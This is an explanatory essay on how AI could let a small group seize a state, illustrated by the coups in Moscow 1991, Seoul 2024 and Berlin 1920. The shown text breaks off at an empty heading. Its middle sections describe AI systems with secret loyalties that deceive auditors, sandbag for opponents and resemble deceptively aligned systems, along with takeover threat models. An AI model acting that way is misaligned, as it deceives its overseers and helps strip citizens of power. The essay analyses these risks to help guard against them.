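# When AI could make it feasible to seize an economy, a military or a government, and what changes the odds

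## What a takeover is and whose cooperation it needs

In an AI-enabled takeover, a small group uses artificial intelligence to gain control of a state, its armed forces or most of its economy, without the checks that previously limited the group's power. There is no known case. Nobody seizes or holds power alone, because rulers need soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to produce, and all of these people can refuse. If AI systems could do the same work without refusing, a group too small or too unpopular to take power today might succeed.

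*Necessary cooperation* means the work that an attempt to take or keep power needs from soldiers, officials, workers and suppliers to succeed. *Substitution* means AI or machines doing work that once needed people who could refuse.

### Coups, self-coups and backsliding

A coup is an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the head of government. This definition follows *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011), which compared the definitions in 14 earlier studies. The target must be the chief executive, so a revolt by Nepalese police over food rations was only a mutiny. The perpetrators must belong to the state whose leader they target, which rules out the Tanzanian army's overthrow of Idi Amin in Uganda in 1979. The attempt must be illegal, but it doesn't have to involve any deaths. Powell and Thyne count a coup as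 successful if the perpetrators hold power for seven days, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, uses the same three elements and notes that international law does not definitively define a coup.

In Niger in 2023, for example, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, the commander of the presidential guard, overthrew the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum. Tchiani blamed the government for corruption and for failing to contain a jihadist insurgency, coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou writes in *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (allAfrica, 2026).

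In a self-coup, a sitting head of government illegally removes the legislature, the courts or other limits on the office. On 5 April 1992 President Alberto Fujimori of Peru dissolved Congress and suspended the judiciary, although the constitution prohibited dissolving the Senate at all. According to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 1993* (1993), Fujimori defended this as necessary for reform, fighting corruption and the war against the Shining Path insurgency. According to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *The Situation Since April 5, 1992*, troops backed by tanks occupied the Palace of Justice, soldiers shut legislators out of their offices, and within three weeks the government's decrees had removed 13 Supreme Court justices and 130 other people, including judges and prosecutors.

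Fujimori needed those troops because a president who breaks the constitution may have no force at hand and has to find accomplices, whereas an army can bring down a government by itself. In *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*, Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022) identified 31 self-coups since the middle of the twentieth century and found that military backing separated the successes from the failures. They count the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021 among the failures. Self-coups succeeded in 18 of 21 cases under dictatorships and 2 of 7 under presidential democracies. The numbers are too small to give reliable rates, but the gap is what one would expect if dictators have usually secured the army's loyalty beforehand and elected presidents have not.

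Backsliding is slower and often legal. An elected government removes democratic checks step by step, by using its majority to pass laws that widen its powers, relying on emergency decrees or having the constitution rewritten. The result can be the same as that of a self-coup, but Pion-Berlin and colleagues distinguish the two by procedure. *Incumbent takeovers*, a study of leaders who enlarge their own power in office, cites Viktor Orbán's expansion of power in Hungary as a recent example of an elected leader subverting democracy. Orbán's party held the majority in parliament and could change the rules by voting, and no troops occupied the building. This route depends much less on soldiers and much more on legislators, judges and officials.

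These categories do not cover every way of using AI to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), three researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, describe how a small group might use it to seize a state. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to try. Only the military officials would be staging a coup as Powell and Thyne define it. A head of state would be carrying out a self-coup, which Powell and Thyne left out of their data, and a company executive is not part of the state. Davidson and colleagues also mention that a company with a lasting monopoly on AI might outgrow the rest of the country until it owns most of the resources, perhaps without breaking any law, though they do not judge how plausible this is. *Takeover* covers all of these outcomes.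 Backsliding counts as a takeover only if it goes far enough to free the government from the checks it started with.

### Why even dictators depend on others

Dependence on other people's cooperation is easiest to see in dictatorships, where no fair election limits the ruler's power. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) counts 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008 by something other than a natural death or a constitutional procedure. Of the 303 whose manner of removal is clear, insiders from the leader's own circle, government or security forces removed 205, or about two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. Because the count excludes dictators who died naturally in office or handed over power by rule, it doesn't show that insiders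 remove most dictators.

Svolik's explanation starts from the *ruling coalition*, the people who support a dictator and who, together with the dictator, hold enough power to keep the regime alive. They may be generals, party officials or business families. No court can enforce the bargain between them and the dictator, so only the allies' threat of removal stops the dictator from taking a larger share of power. Because a rebellion may fail, the allies hesitate, and each power grab that goes unpunished makes the next one safer for the dictator. Most dictators remain in what Svolik calls contested autocracy, where their allies can still credibly threaten to remove them. A few, such as Stalin after the purges, become established autocrats, whom no ally can credibly threaten. Established autocrats tend to leave office for reasons unconnected with their allies. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign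 army brought down Saddam Hussein, and an uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi.

Established autocracies show roughly how much power a ruler could gain without machines. Stalin could replace any particular official or general, but he still needed somebody to do the job. Relying on force is also risky, because soldiers who can put down a revolt can also turn on the government. Once a regime cannot survive without them, they can demand privileges and influence over policy. Svolik notes that Tunisia's president Zine El Abidine Ben Ali kept the army small and badly equipped for this reason.

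Selectorate theory describes the same dependence with two quantities. The selectorate, S, is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition, W, is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* explains that a leader has to give the members of W just enough that they would not do better under a rival. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2020) argues that a larger W pushes leaders towards effective public policy. Arena and Nicoletti dispute that prediction but keep the size of W at the centre of the theory. Replacing coalition members with machines would shrink W, because a machine that does a member's work does not need to be rewarded for its support.

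Tchiani's own position shows this dependence. On 29 August 2026 soldiers, some of them from the fronts where jihadists had inflicted the heaviest losses, seized an air base in Niger's capital and fought near the presidential palace. Powell and Thyne have provisionally listed this as a coup attempt. The mutineers outnumbered the presidential guard and held the base until Russia's Africa Corps, which has some 200 to 300 personnel in the country, intervened on the ground and from the air, according to *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026). Foreign troops are an old and partial substitute for local soldiers. The Russian troops do not share the local ranks' grievances, but they answer to Moscow, so a ruler who relies on them depends on Moscow instead.

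Takeover attempts vary widely in how much cooperation they need. Davidson and colleagues point out that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such attempts succeeded because the rest of the army stayed out, whether from fear of bloodshed, confusion or a belief that the matter was already settled. So AI could make a coup easier without replacing an entire army. It might be enough to replace a few units and keep the others from intervening.

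Most of the necessary cooperation comes from soldiers and police, officials, workers, and taxpayers. Soldiers and police provide force, and can refuse to use it or use it against whoever gives the orders. Officials turn orders into taxes, permits, arrests and court cases. Their refusal can at least make an abuse public, as in 1973, when the US attorney general resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating President Nixon. Workers provide output and can strike, while taxpayers provide revenue and can withhold it. Large undertakings have always required large workforces. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak. Whoever runs such a project has to convince its staff that the work is good, or at least acceptable.

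Technology suppliers, by contrast, become more important when a ruler replaces soldiers with machines, because somebody has to build the machines, run the models and keep the data centres going. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. The power to refuse a ruler, once spread among millions of people, could therefore rest with a handful of firms. Whether that is a stronger or weaker check depends on who runs the firms and whether the state can compel them.

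### Three risk factors

The 2025 Forethought report examines how AI could remove this dependence if it surpassed top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, including weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. It first considers how many copies of such an AI one company could run. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate from the research organisation Epoch AI that the largest AI company might have about 10^23 computing operations per second in 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI matched the brain's efficiency, the company could run between a million (10^23 ÷ 10^17) and ten billion (10^23 ÷ 10^13) copies at human speed. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, compared with about 1,800 for the average American worker, so even a million copies could do the work of about five million people.

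The range covers four orders of magnitude, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumption about efficiency. It also counts only thinking, while replacing infantry or factory workers would take robots as well. The paper acknowledges that building robots able to match people at every task would need significant further progress. Still, the estimate makes the central claim concrete, which is that a few people in charge of one company or agency could have a workforce the size of a state's, with no employees to persuade.

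Davidson and colleagues then identify three conditions under which such a workforce would make a coup more likely.

*Singular loyalty* describes an AI system openly built to put obedience to one person or small group above the law and institutions. In one of the paper's scenarios, a military buys robots to replace soldiers during a crisis. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first when the two conflict. No one is planning a coup, but a later president could find that the robots obey some illegal orders. The paper predicts some pressure for systems that follow the law, especially in the military and government, where it anticipates significant scrutiny. It also warns that leaders may push the other way, that a crisis may cut testing short, and that the correct behaviour is hard to write down. The last problem seems the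 hardest to solve, because a machine that refuses illegal orders has to decide what is illegal, sometimes in the middle of a constitutional dispute, and commanders may reasonably hesitate to give it that discretion.

*Secret loyalty* describes an AI system that seems to serve its institution but covertly serves someone else. It resembles a human spy, except that an entire AI workforce can be derived from one compromised model. As an April 2025 paper uses the term, a secretly loyal system is more capable than a backdoor, a hidden trigger that produces a few preset behaviours, because it would pursue its principal's interests flexibly in situations nobody had foreseen. The paper describes the deception that developers could train into models at the time as basic and easy to discover. It raises concerns about later systems, and about auditors who have weaker AI than the company they are auditing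 or who cannot see its training data.

*Exclusive access* means that a few people have much stronger AI than everyone who could oppose them. It can arise between organisations, if one developer pulls far ahead or a government merges all development into a single project. It can also arise within an organisation, if executives restrict the best models on security grounds and AI systems take over the work of the researchers who used to need access. The evidence is mixed. The cost of developing the most advanced models was rising about 2.5 times a year, which favours the richest few. But the computation needed to reach any given level was falling threefold a year, and the number of groups training models near the frontier had grown from four before 2020 to more than twenty. Rivals typically catch up after a year or two, but people disagree about how much a lead of that length is worth. Davidson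 estimates a 40 percent chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone brings as much progress as three years at recent rates. If so, a lead of a few months could be decisive. If progress stays gradual, exclusive access is much harder to sustain.

AI systems with singular or secret loyalties endanger a state mainly once its government or army has deployed them. Exclusive access can be dangerous without any such deployment. Someone with far better AI than anyone else could use it for political strategy and propaganda, or in the extreme case to design and build weapons in secret, even if the state's forces were entirely human. Exclusive access could also help them hack military robots, but only if the army has already bought some. Keeping AI out of a country's chain of command therefore blocks several routes to a takeover, but not all of them.

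The three conditions also reinforce one another. An executive whose AI research systems are openly loyal to them can order those systems to build secret loyalty into the next generation of models, with no human engineers left to object. Exclusive access to the best AI helps hide that loyalty from outside auditors, and a head of state can use such access to get advice on which military systems would obey an illegal order. Secret loyalty also produces exclusive access, because a model can do its best work for its principal while underperforming for everyone else and misleading the principal's opponents.

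This makes the combined risk higher than three independent risks would be. It also creates a long series of steps, and somebody could notice at any of them. Davidson and colleagues accept that people could detect the planting of secret loyalties if they still oversaw AI development, so much depends on whether human researchers stay involved. The historical premise of the argument is well supported. The rest is reasoning about systems that did not exist when they wrote, illustrated with invented scenarios. Forethought did not attach probabilities to the routes until 2026.

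### From one government to lasting control

A successful takeover of one state could still be local and brief. Stead and Hobbs reserve the term *extreme AI-driven power concentration* for a larger outcome with three components. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire economic, political or military power, or power over what people know and believe (acquisition). They must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people (disempowerment). And the new order must sustain itself so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it (entrenchment).

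Niger's junta shows why the third component deserves separate treatment. Tchiani took power in 2023 without using AI, and the regime has since dissolved the political parties and extended military rule to at least 2030. Yet three years after the coup, the regime's own soldiers nearly brought it down. Historically, such regimes have fallen because of disloyal allies, a population whose labour the ruler needed, foreign rivals or the ruler's own death. Stead and Hobbs list ways AI could weaken each of these threats, such as letting a leader act through loyal systems instead of a ruling coalition, or fixing a set of values in machines that do not age.

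Even an entrenched ruler of one country would still have to contend with the others. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, no company earns as much as one percent, and no single institution makes all the important decisions. Someone who seized one government could therefore still be far from controlling the world. They would be closer if that country led in AI. Davidson and colleagues argue that very rapid progress might give the leading country extreme dominance over the rest, and whoever had seized it could then extend their control abroad. This again depends on how large the country's technical lead is and how long it lasts.

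The same openings would help an AI system that sought power for itself. AI safety researchers worry about *deceptive alignment*, in which a system acquires unintended goals in training and hides them until it can act. A secretly loyal system would behave in much the same way, except that a person would have given it the hidden goal on purpose. Either system would benefit from audits that miss concealed aims, AI development without human oversight, and armed forces that can act without soldiers' agreement. Someone might also stage a coup with AI systems that seem obedient and then lose power to them. Many of the same safeguards therefore work against both dangers. Training a model to obey its owner faithfully is an exception, because it guards against a model that seeks power for itself but not against an owner who uses the model to seize power.

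Any case, whether historical or hypothetical, raises four questions:

1. Whose cooperation did the attempt need? The answer may be a whole civil service, or a few battalions and the inaction of the rest.
2. Could AI replace that cooperation? Desk work, physical force and the public's acceptance of a new ruler are different things to replace.
3. Who would control the replacement? It might be the leader who gives the orders, the company that supplies the system, or someone with a hidden hold on it.
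4. Who could notice the attempt and stop it in time? Noticing is of little use to people who no longer have anything to withhold.

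## Soldiers who would not act: Moscow 1991 and Seoul 2024

In August 1991 the heads of the Soviet army, police and security service attempted a coup against the Soviet president. In December 2024 the president of South Korea attempted a self-coup, sending troops against the country's parliament. Both attempts had overwhelming force behind them on paper, but the one in Moscow lasted less than three days and the one in Seoul about six hours. In each case many of the people who had to carry out the orders held back.

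### Moscow, 19 to 21 August 1991

Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, was about to sign a treaty that would hand much of the central government's power to the republics. On 18 August a delegation arrived at his holiday house in Crimea to demand a state of emergency. He refused, and the plotters cut the telephone lines and kept him there under guard. Early the next morning state radio and television announced that the president was ill and that an emergency committee of eight now ran the country. Its members included the vice-president, Gennady Yanayev, the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, the interior minister, Boris Pugo, and the chairman of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov. Several thousand soldiers drove into Moscow with hundreds of tanks and armoured vehicles.

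The committee's main opponent was Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic. Alpha, a KGB special unit, had taken up position near his country house but received no order to arrest him. Yeltsin drove to the Russian parliament building, climbed onto a tank outside it, called the committee illegal and appealed for a general strike. Sergei Yevdokimov, a tank battalion major, joined him with a handful of tanks. Tens of thousands of people built barricades and argued with the tank crews. At the committee's televised press conference, Yanayev's hands shook. That evening the main news programme showed Yeltsin on the tank, although the committee supposedly controlled broadcasting.

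The committee's commanders prepared to storm the building on the night of 20 August. Officers who inspected the site reported that an assault would kill many civilians. Alpha's officers declined to take part, and the heads of the air force and the airborne troops would not support it. Kryuchkov and Yazov later denied ordering any assault, so it remains uncertain how far the soldiers' refusal prevented one and how far the plotters lost their nerve. Three young men died that night when a crowd tried to block a column of armoured vehicles in an underpass. In the morning Yazov ordered the troops out of the city.

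Pugo shot himself before investigators could arrest him. The others went to prison to await trial. In February 1994, more than two years after the collapse of the Soviet state they had meant to save, the Russian parliament granted them an amnesty before any verdict. One accused general, Valentin Varennikov, rejected the amnesty, stood trial and was acquitted.

### Seoul, 3 and 4 December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television shortly before 10:30 p.m. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that he had first called 11 cabinet members to his office, but that several of them testified he simply informed them of the decision. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly, or 151 of its 300 members, demands it. Lifting it therefore depended on whether the lawmakers could meet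 and vote. The martial law commander banned all political activity, and the police then closed the Assembly to everyone, including its members.

Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who had to approve any helicopter crossing Seoul's airspace, caused the first serious delay. He refused the special forces three times, starting at 22:46, because they would not state their purpose clearly. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) puts the delay at 40 minutes. The helicopters arrived at 23:40. Meanwhile, citizens had gathered at the Assembly and opposition lawmakers were climbing its walls, according to the law professor Kwak Nohyun in *South Korea's Impeachment Tests* (2025). At about one in the morning, some 80 minutes after the helicopters arrived, 190 members voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon complied roughly three hours later.

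The troops at the Assembly could have prevented that vote. Three days later, Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the special forces, said he had defied the defence minister's order to drag the lawmakers out because the order was clearly illegal (Bloomberg, *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers*, 2024). He also said he had refused to issue live ammunition (The Washington Times, 2024). Kwak later testified that Yoon had personally told him to break down the doors, but Yoon's lawyers denied this (The Korea Times, 2024).

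Other refusals came from officials in offices. The military counterintelligence command had orders to seize the election commission's servers, and its legal director and all six of her colleagues objected that this would break the law. The legal director of the army's 1st Corps advised that the orders it had received were illegal, and the corps stayed out while others sent troops. The chief of police sent officers to the Assembly but, by Won's account, did not carry out orders to arrest lawmakers or track down the politicians, journalists and judges on a list.

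Some of these stories have become harder to accept at face value. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun became famous for telling troops to wait on the far side of a bridge instead of entering the Assembly district. One special prosecutor saw this as passive resistance or refusal and did not charge him. Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports that a second prosecution team indicted Cho in August 2026, arguing that he had already sent men towards the Assembly and did not promptly withdraw them when the order to remove lawmakers came. The same team charged Hong Jang-won, a deputy intelligence chief who had disclosed the arrest orders (Jeong 2026, *Hong Jang-won and Cho Sung-hyun Sent to Trial*). Officers facing prison have a strong reason to describe hesitation as principle, and both cases are still undecided.

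The judges who sentenced five commanders in September 2026 attributed the lack of violence at the Assembly partly to the passivity of field officers and soldiers and partly to the citizens who resisted them. *Martial Law Commanders All Sent to Prison* (Choi, 2026) reports that the court did not think this excused the commanders. Kwak received nine years, although the judges gave him credit for helping to establish what had happened. *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the other four received between 10 and 18 years. Kwak said he had refused the decisive order, but in the court's view he had also led the deployment that made it possible. An attempt can therefore fail even when people obey most of their orders, if they refuse the last one.

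Fear of punishment may have slowed the troops as much as conscience did. Semafor's *South Korea's military resisted martial law attempt* (2024) reports that one lawmaker thought they were deliberately moving slowly, perhaps because participants in earlier coups had faced prosecution. Those who took part this time have faced it too. The Constitutional Court upheld Yoon's impeachment by eight votes to none (ICONnect, *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*), and he lost office in April 2025. On 19 February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. Yoon maintains that the decree was a legitimate use of presidential power, while prosecutors want the death penalty, and the appeal verdict is due on 26 January 2027 (Hwang, *Two years after martial law*, 2026). A separate seven-year sentence, partly for using presidential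 guards to obstruct his arrest, became final in July.

On 4 December 2026 an appeal court cut another of Yoon's sentences from 30 years to 23. That case concerns drones he sent into North Korea to provoke a reaction that would give him a pretext for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026).

### Joining the side that will win

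The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who interviewed participants in Ghana's coups, offers an explanation that fits both collapses. In *Seizing Power* (2014), he treats a coup as a coordination problem, rather than a battle that the stronger side wins or an election in which officers support the side they prefer. Most officers want above all to avoid fighting their colleagues or ending up on the losing side. Each therefore tries to guess what the others will do, and may join plotters they dislike if everyone else seems to be joining.

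Plotters win by what Singh calls "making a fact", which means persuading the rest of the army that the matter is already settled. So many coups begin at a radio station because a broadcast reaches every officer at once, and each officer knows that the others have heard it too. Sergeants usually have to seize a transmitter to do this, but generals can also summon subordinates and issue orders, making the outcome look decided before anyone has time to confer.

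The Moscow committee began with all the advantages of rank but then let Yeltsin appear on the evening news. Yoon also began with a broadcast and the whole chain of command. But the Assembly's vote gave every officer a public reason to think that the others would stop obeying, and anyone who obeyed after one in the morning was joining a side that had already lost legally. In Singh's account, the officers need not have been democrats. His account also makes outcomes hard to predict, since the same army might have backed Yoon if the vote had come an hour later.

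### Coups won by a handful of soldiers

Singh's account explains how Major Maurice Kouandété could win with 60 soldiers in Dahomey and Jerry Rawlings with ten in Ghana. Rawlings had support beyond his ten soldiers, because he had already ruled Ghana briefly in 1979 and had a large following in the ranks.

Gabon is a weaker example. About 150 soldiers arrested President Léon M'ba in February 1964 (the report by Davidson and colleagues gives the year as 1963). Gabon's army did not stop them, but French troops landed and restored M'ba to office within about two days, so the coup failed Powell and Thyne's seven-day test. The soldiers had kept other Gabonese from intervening but had either overlooked France or misjudged how it would respond.

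A plotter with AI might likewise need only a small automated force. Fielding sixty machines that can hold a palace and a broadcasting centre is much less technically demanding than fielding a robot army, and whoever could command or reprogram those machines would control the deciding force.

But soldiers might not stand aside for machines as they did for Kouandété's men. They stayed in barracks partly because they were reluctant to shoot comrades, and they would have no such reluctance about robots. Sixty machines would also be weaker evidence than sixty soldiers that the plotters had friends in the army, because they would show only that somebody had access to machines. On the other hand, a crowd cannot win over a machine by talking to it, as Muscovites did with tank crews, so the plotters could rely on their machines through a long standoff.

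### The same argument as a model

*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) turns this kind of coordination problem into a model that can be fitted to historical data. Each potential participant, such as an officer, a politician or an ordinary citizen, either joins the coup or stays out. The coup succeeds if the share who join is at least θ, the strength of the regime. Those who join gain b if the coup succeeds and lose k if it fails. Each person has only a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of θ.

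Joining makes sense if P × b exceeds (1 − P) × k, where P is the chance of success, b is the benefit of joining a successful attempt and k is the loss from joining a failed one. As people's private estimates become very accurate, everyone joins if the regime's strength is below b / (b + k), and nobody joins if it is above. If b equals k, this threshold is 0.5, so a regime with a strength of 0.6 survives. It would fall if 60 percent of people joined, but no one expects enough of the others to join.

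Suppose, in this simple version, that machines do the work of 20 percent of the participants. The plotters then need only 40 percent from people, which is below the tipping point, so everybody joins. In this example, the machines replace some of the human supporters the plotters need and also lead people to join.

But machines may also reduce what supporters can expect to gain, since a ruler who could manage without them has less reason to reward them. If the benefit falls to half the cost, the tipping point drops to one-third. The plotters still need 40 percent, which is now above the tipping point, so nobody joins. A partly automated coup may therefore fail because its human helpers expect too little reward, a problem that a coup without human helpers does not face.

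The simple version of the model, in which participation is either full or zero, is too simple to describe any real event, and Baker and colleagues note that laboratory experiments have given only limited support to predictions of this type. In Seoul, some units obeyed, some moved slowly and some never left their bases. The fuller version of the model allows for this mix by letting people misjudge the regime's strength.

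### How often coups happen, and where

Powell and Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about two-thirds of them in Africa and Latin America. Almost half, 227, succeeded. Baker and colleagues use a different dataset, from the Cline Center at the University of Illinois, that covers about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. Its broader definition includes attempts to displace the leadership of any branch of government, so an event like Seoul's could qualify. They find coup activity in 839 of 10,764 country-years, about 8 percent, with success in 376.

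Mature, rich democracies hardly appear in these lists. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy had fallen, by coup or otherwise, in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. In the Cline Center figures, the average score on the Polity index, which runs from −10 for full autocracy to +10 for full democracy, was −0.5 in years without a coup, −2.4 in years with a failed one and −4.0 in years with a successful one. Economies grew by 1.9 percent in years without coups and shrank by 2.1 percent in years with successful ones. French generals did attempt a putsch from Algiers in 1961, but it collapsed within days, after conscripts heard President de Gaulle on their transistor radios ordering them not to obey the generals.

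Democracies are rarely attacked, and the reason matters for the future. Baker and colleagues use structural estimates to separate how desirable a coup is from how strong the regime is and how good people's information is. Higher incomes, faster growth, older regimes and more democracy are all associated with coups being less desirable. They find no comparable evidence that democracies are better at surviving an attempt once it starts, and in one version of the full model, more democratic regimes are slightly weaker.

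They then rerun history with one factor changed at a time, using a smaller sample of 398 coup-years, 173 of them successful:

| Change of one standard deviation | Coup-years | Successful | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (observed) | 398 | 173 | 225 |
| More democracy | 370 | 163 | 207 |
| More coup-proofing | 398 | 200 | 198 |
| More reliable information | 398 | 173 | 225 |

A one-standard-deviation rise in democracy is a large political change, about seven points on the Polity index, yet it removes only 7 percent of coups. Coup-proofing measures, such as dividing a regime's forces, are supposed to protect the regime but go with 16 percent more successful coups. The most likely reason, as Baker and colleagues suggest, is that frightened governments adopt them, so the figure should not count as evidence that the measures do harm. Better information barely affects how many coups succeed.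 It reduces the number of widely supported coups that fail from three to about one, but three cases are too few to support a conclusion.

The study's model assumes that a regime's strength has no effect on whether anyone attempts a coup, so the total number of attempts stays at 398 when coup-proofing changes. Real plotters surely consider their chances. If automation made success more likely, attempts would probably become more common too, and the model cannot capture that increase.

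The other problem is that Baker and colleagues classify 198 attempts as weak, meaning conspiracies with few participants, and every one of them failed. That seems to contradict Dahomey and Ghana. But the Cline Center uses "conspiracy" for plots that the authorities uncovered before anyone acted, and such plots fail by definition. Without them, the success rate rises from 45 to 59 percent. The 198 failures are therefore better evidence about the effect of being discovered than about the effect of being small. Automation could help plotters avoid discovery before they act, because a plot that needs fewer people has fewer who can give it away.

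If low desirability protects democracies, that protection may also be less secure than it looks from the record. The model measures the benefits of a takeover relative to the consequences of failing, so someone who faced little risk of exposure or punishment might find an attempt worthwhile even in a rich and stable country. South Korea was rich and stable in 2024, and its president still attempted a takeover.

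### What one refusal in a hundred is worth

The more people an attempt needs, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse. Suppose an attempt fails if any helper refuses, and each refuses with a probability of 1 percent, independently of the others. The chance that all of them comply is about 0.7 percent with 500 helpers (0.99^500) and about 82 percent with 20 (0.99^20). A plotter who could replace 480 of the 500 with machines that always obeyed would make full compliance more than a hundred times as likely.

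But people do not refuse independently. They watch one another, hear the same broadcasts and take advice from the same lawyers, and Singh's whole argument is that each officer's choice depends on what the others seem likely to do. Refusals therefore come in clusters. Imagine that nine nights out of ten are quiet, and each helper refuses with a probability of only 0.1 percent. On the tenth night the orders look doubtful, a crowd is outside, and the probability is 9.1 percent. The average is still 1 percent, but the results are very different:

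| How refusals are related | All 500 comply | All 20 comply |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.7% | 82% |
| Quiet and doubtful nights | 55% | 90% |
| Everyone decides as one | 99% | 99% |

Assuming that people decide independently therefore makes a large staff look like a much better safeguard than it is, and exaggerates how much a plotter gains by shrinking it. All 500 people may well obey on a quiet night, but about 45 refuse when there is doubt, which is closer to what happened in Moscow and Seoul.

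Assuming that every helper must comply also makes the estimated chance of success too low. Yoon's troops reached the Assembly despite Colonel Kim and the lawyers. If an attempt with 500 independent helpers could survive five refusals, its chance of success would rise from 0.7 percent to about 62 percent. The number of helpers matters less than whether anyone who refuses holds a post that the plotters cannot bypass, and whether others learn of the refusal in time to join it.

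Some of those posts are easier to automate than a soldier's. In the Seoul attempt, Colonel Kim asked what a flight was for and withheld clearance. Without his 40-minute delay, the special forces would have arrived at about 23:00, two hours before the vote. Software could take over his task long before a robot could carry a struggling lawmaker out of a chamber. Replacing many such officers with copies of one AI model would also move the odds towards the last row of the table, because identical copies given the same order would tend to make the same decision, whereas the seven lawyers at the counterintelligence command could have disagreed with one another.

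## Civil servants and strikers against a coup: Berlin 1920

In Moscow and Seoul many soldiers held back, but in Berlin in March 1920 rebel troops took the capital without a fight. The coup, known as the Kapp Putsch, still collapsed within days. Its leader, the right-wing civil servant Wolfgang Kapp, declared himself chancellor, but most senior officials refused to work for him, the central bank refused to pay his soldiers, and millions of workers went on strike. Much of the work he could not get done was paperwork, which is easier to automate than fighting.

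### From the march on Berlin to the collapse

The Treaty of Versailles obliged Germany to cut its army to 100,000 men. The government therefore had to disband the Freikorps, volunteer units that it had used against left-wing uprisings. One of them, the Ehrhardt Brigade, had about 5,000 men stationed 20 kilometres outside Berlin. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the troops around the capital, demanded on 10 March that President Friedrich Ebert let the brigade continue. Ebert refused, and Lüttwitz decided to overthrow the government. According to *Der Prozess gegen die Kapp-Putschisten vor dem Reichsgericht* (Körner, 2023), Kapp happened to be visiting Berlin when Lüttwitz recruited him and had made no concrete preparations for governing.

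The brigade set out on the evening of Friday 12 March. That night the defence minister, Gustav Noske, asked his generals to stop it. Arnold Brecht, a senior official at the Chancellery, recalls in a memoir excerpt, *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920* (1966), that only General Walther Reinhardt was willing. General Hans von Seeckt replied that the German army does not shoot at the German army. Ebert and most of the ministers fled to Dresden and later Stuttgart. As they left, the government's press chief handed Brecht a call for a general strike, and Brecht passed it on to the newspapers. He also remembered how unconvincing the decrees of the 1918 revolution had looked without an official stamp, so he put all the Chancellery's metal stamps in his overcoat.

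The brigade reached the Brandenburg Gate at about seven on Saturday morning. Kapp declared the government deposed and the National Assembly dissolved. A man accompanied by two soldiers with hand grenades asked Brecht to work for the new chancellor. Brecht answered that he knew only the constitutional chancellor, and left with the stamps in his pocket. Lüttwitz had promised the troops more pay, but the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, rejected the payment order because Kapp had no authority to issue it. Ehrhardt, the brigade's commander, said he was no bank robber and went without the money. That afternoon the largest union federation backed the strike.

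On Sunday the strike took hold in Berlin, and on Monday it spread across the country. Twelve million people took part, according to Schneider's *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920* (2021). Trains, trams, the post and the telephone service stopped, and no newspapers appeared. Berlin also lost its electricity, gas and water, according to German History in Documents and Images. Kapp offered the unions a share in his government. When their leader, Carl Legien, refused, Kapp threatened strike leaders and pickets with execution. Freikorps soldiers fired on strikers in several places, but the strike went on, and on Tuesday the civil servants' federation formally joined it.

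Kapp had meanwhile found almost nobody willing to join his cabinet, because conservative politicians thought joining would end their careers if the coup failed. He and Lüttwitz gave up on Wednesday 17 March, after politicians from two right-wing parties promised to press for early elections and an amnesty. As the brigade marched out the next day, onlookers booed, and the soldiers fired machine guns into the crowd, killing 12 people. The courts convicted only one of the plotters, Kapp's interior minister, Traugott von Jagow. They gave him the minimum sentence of five years, but Körner writes that he never had to start serving it, officially because of his health.

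### Officials or strikers?

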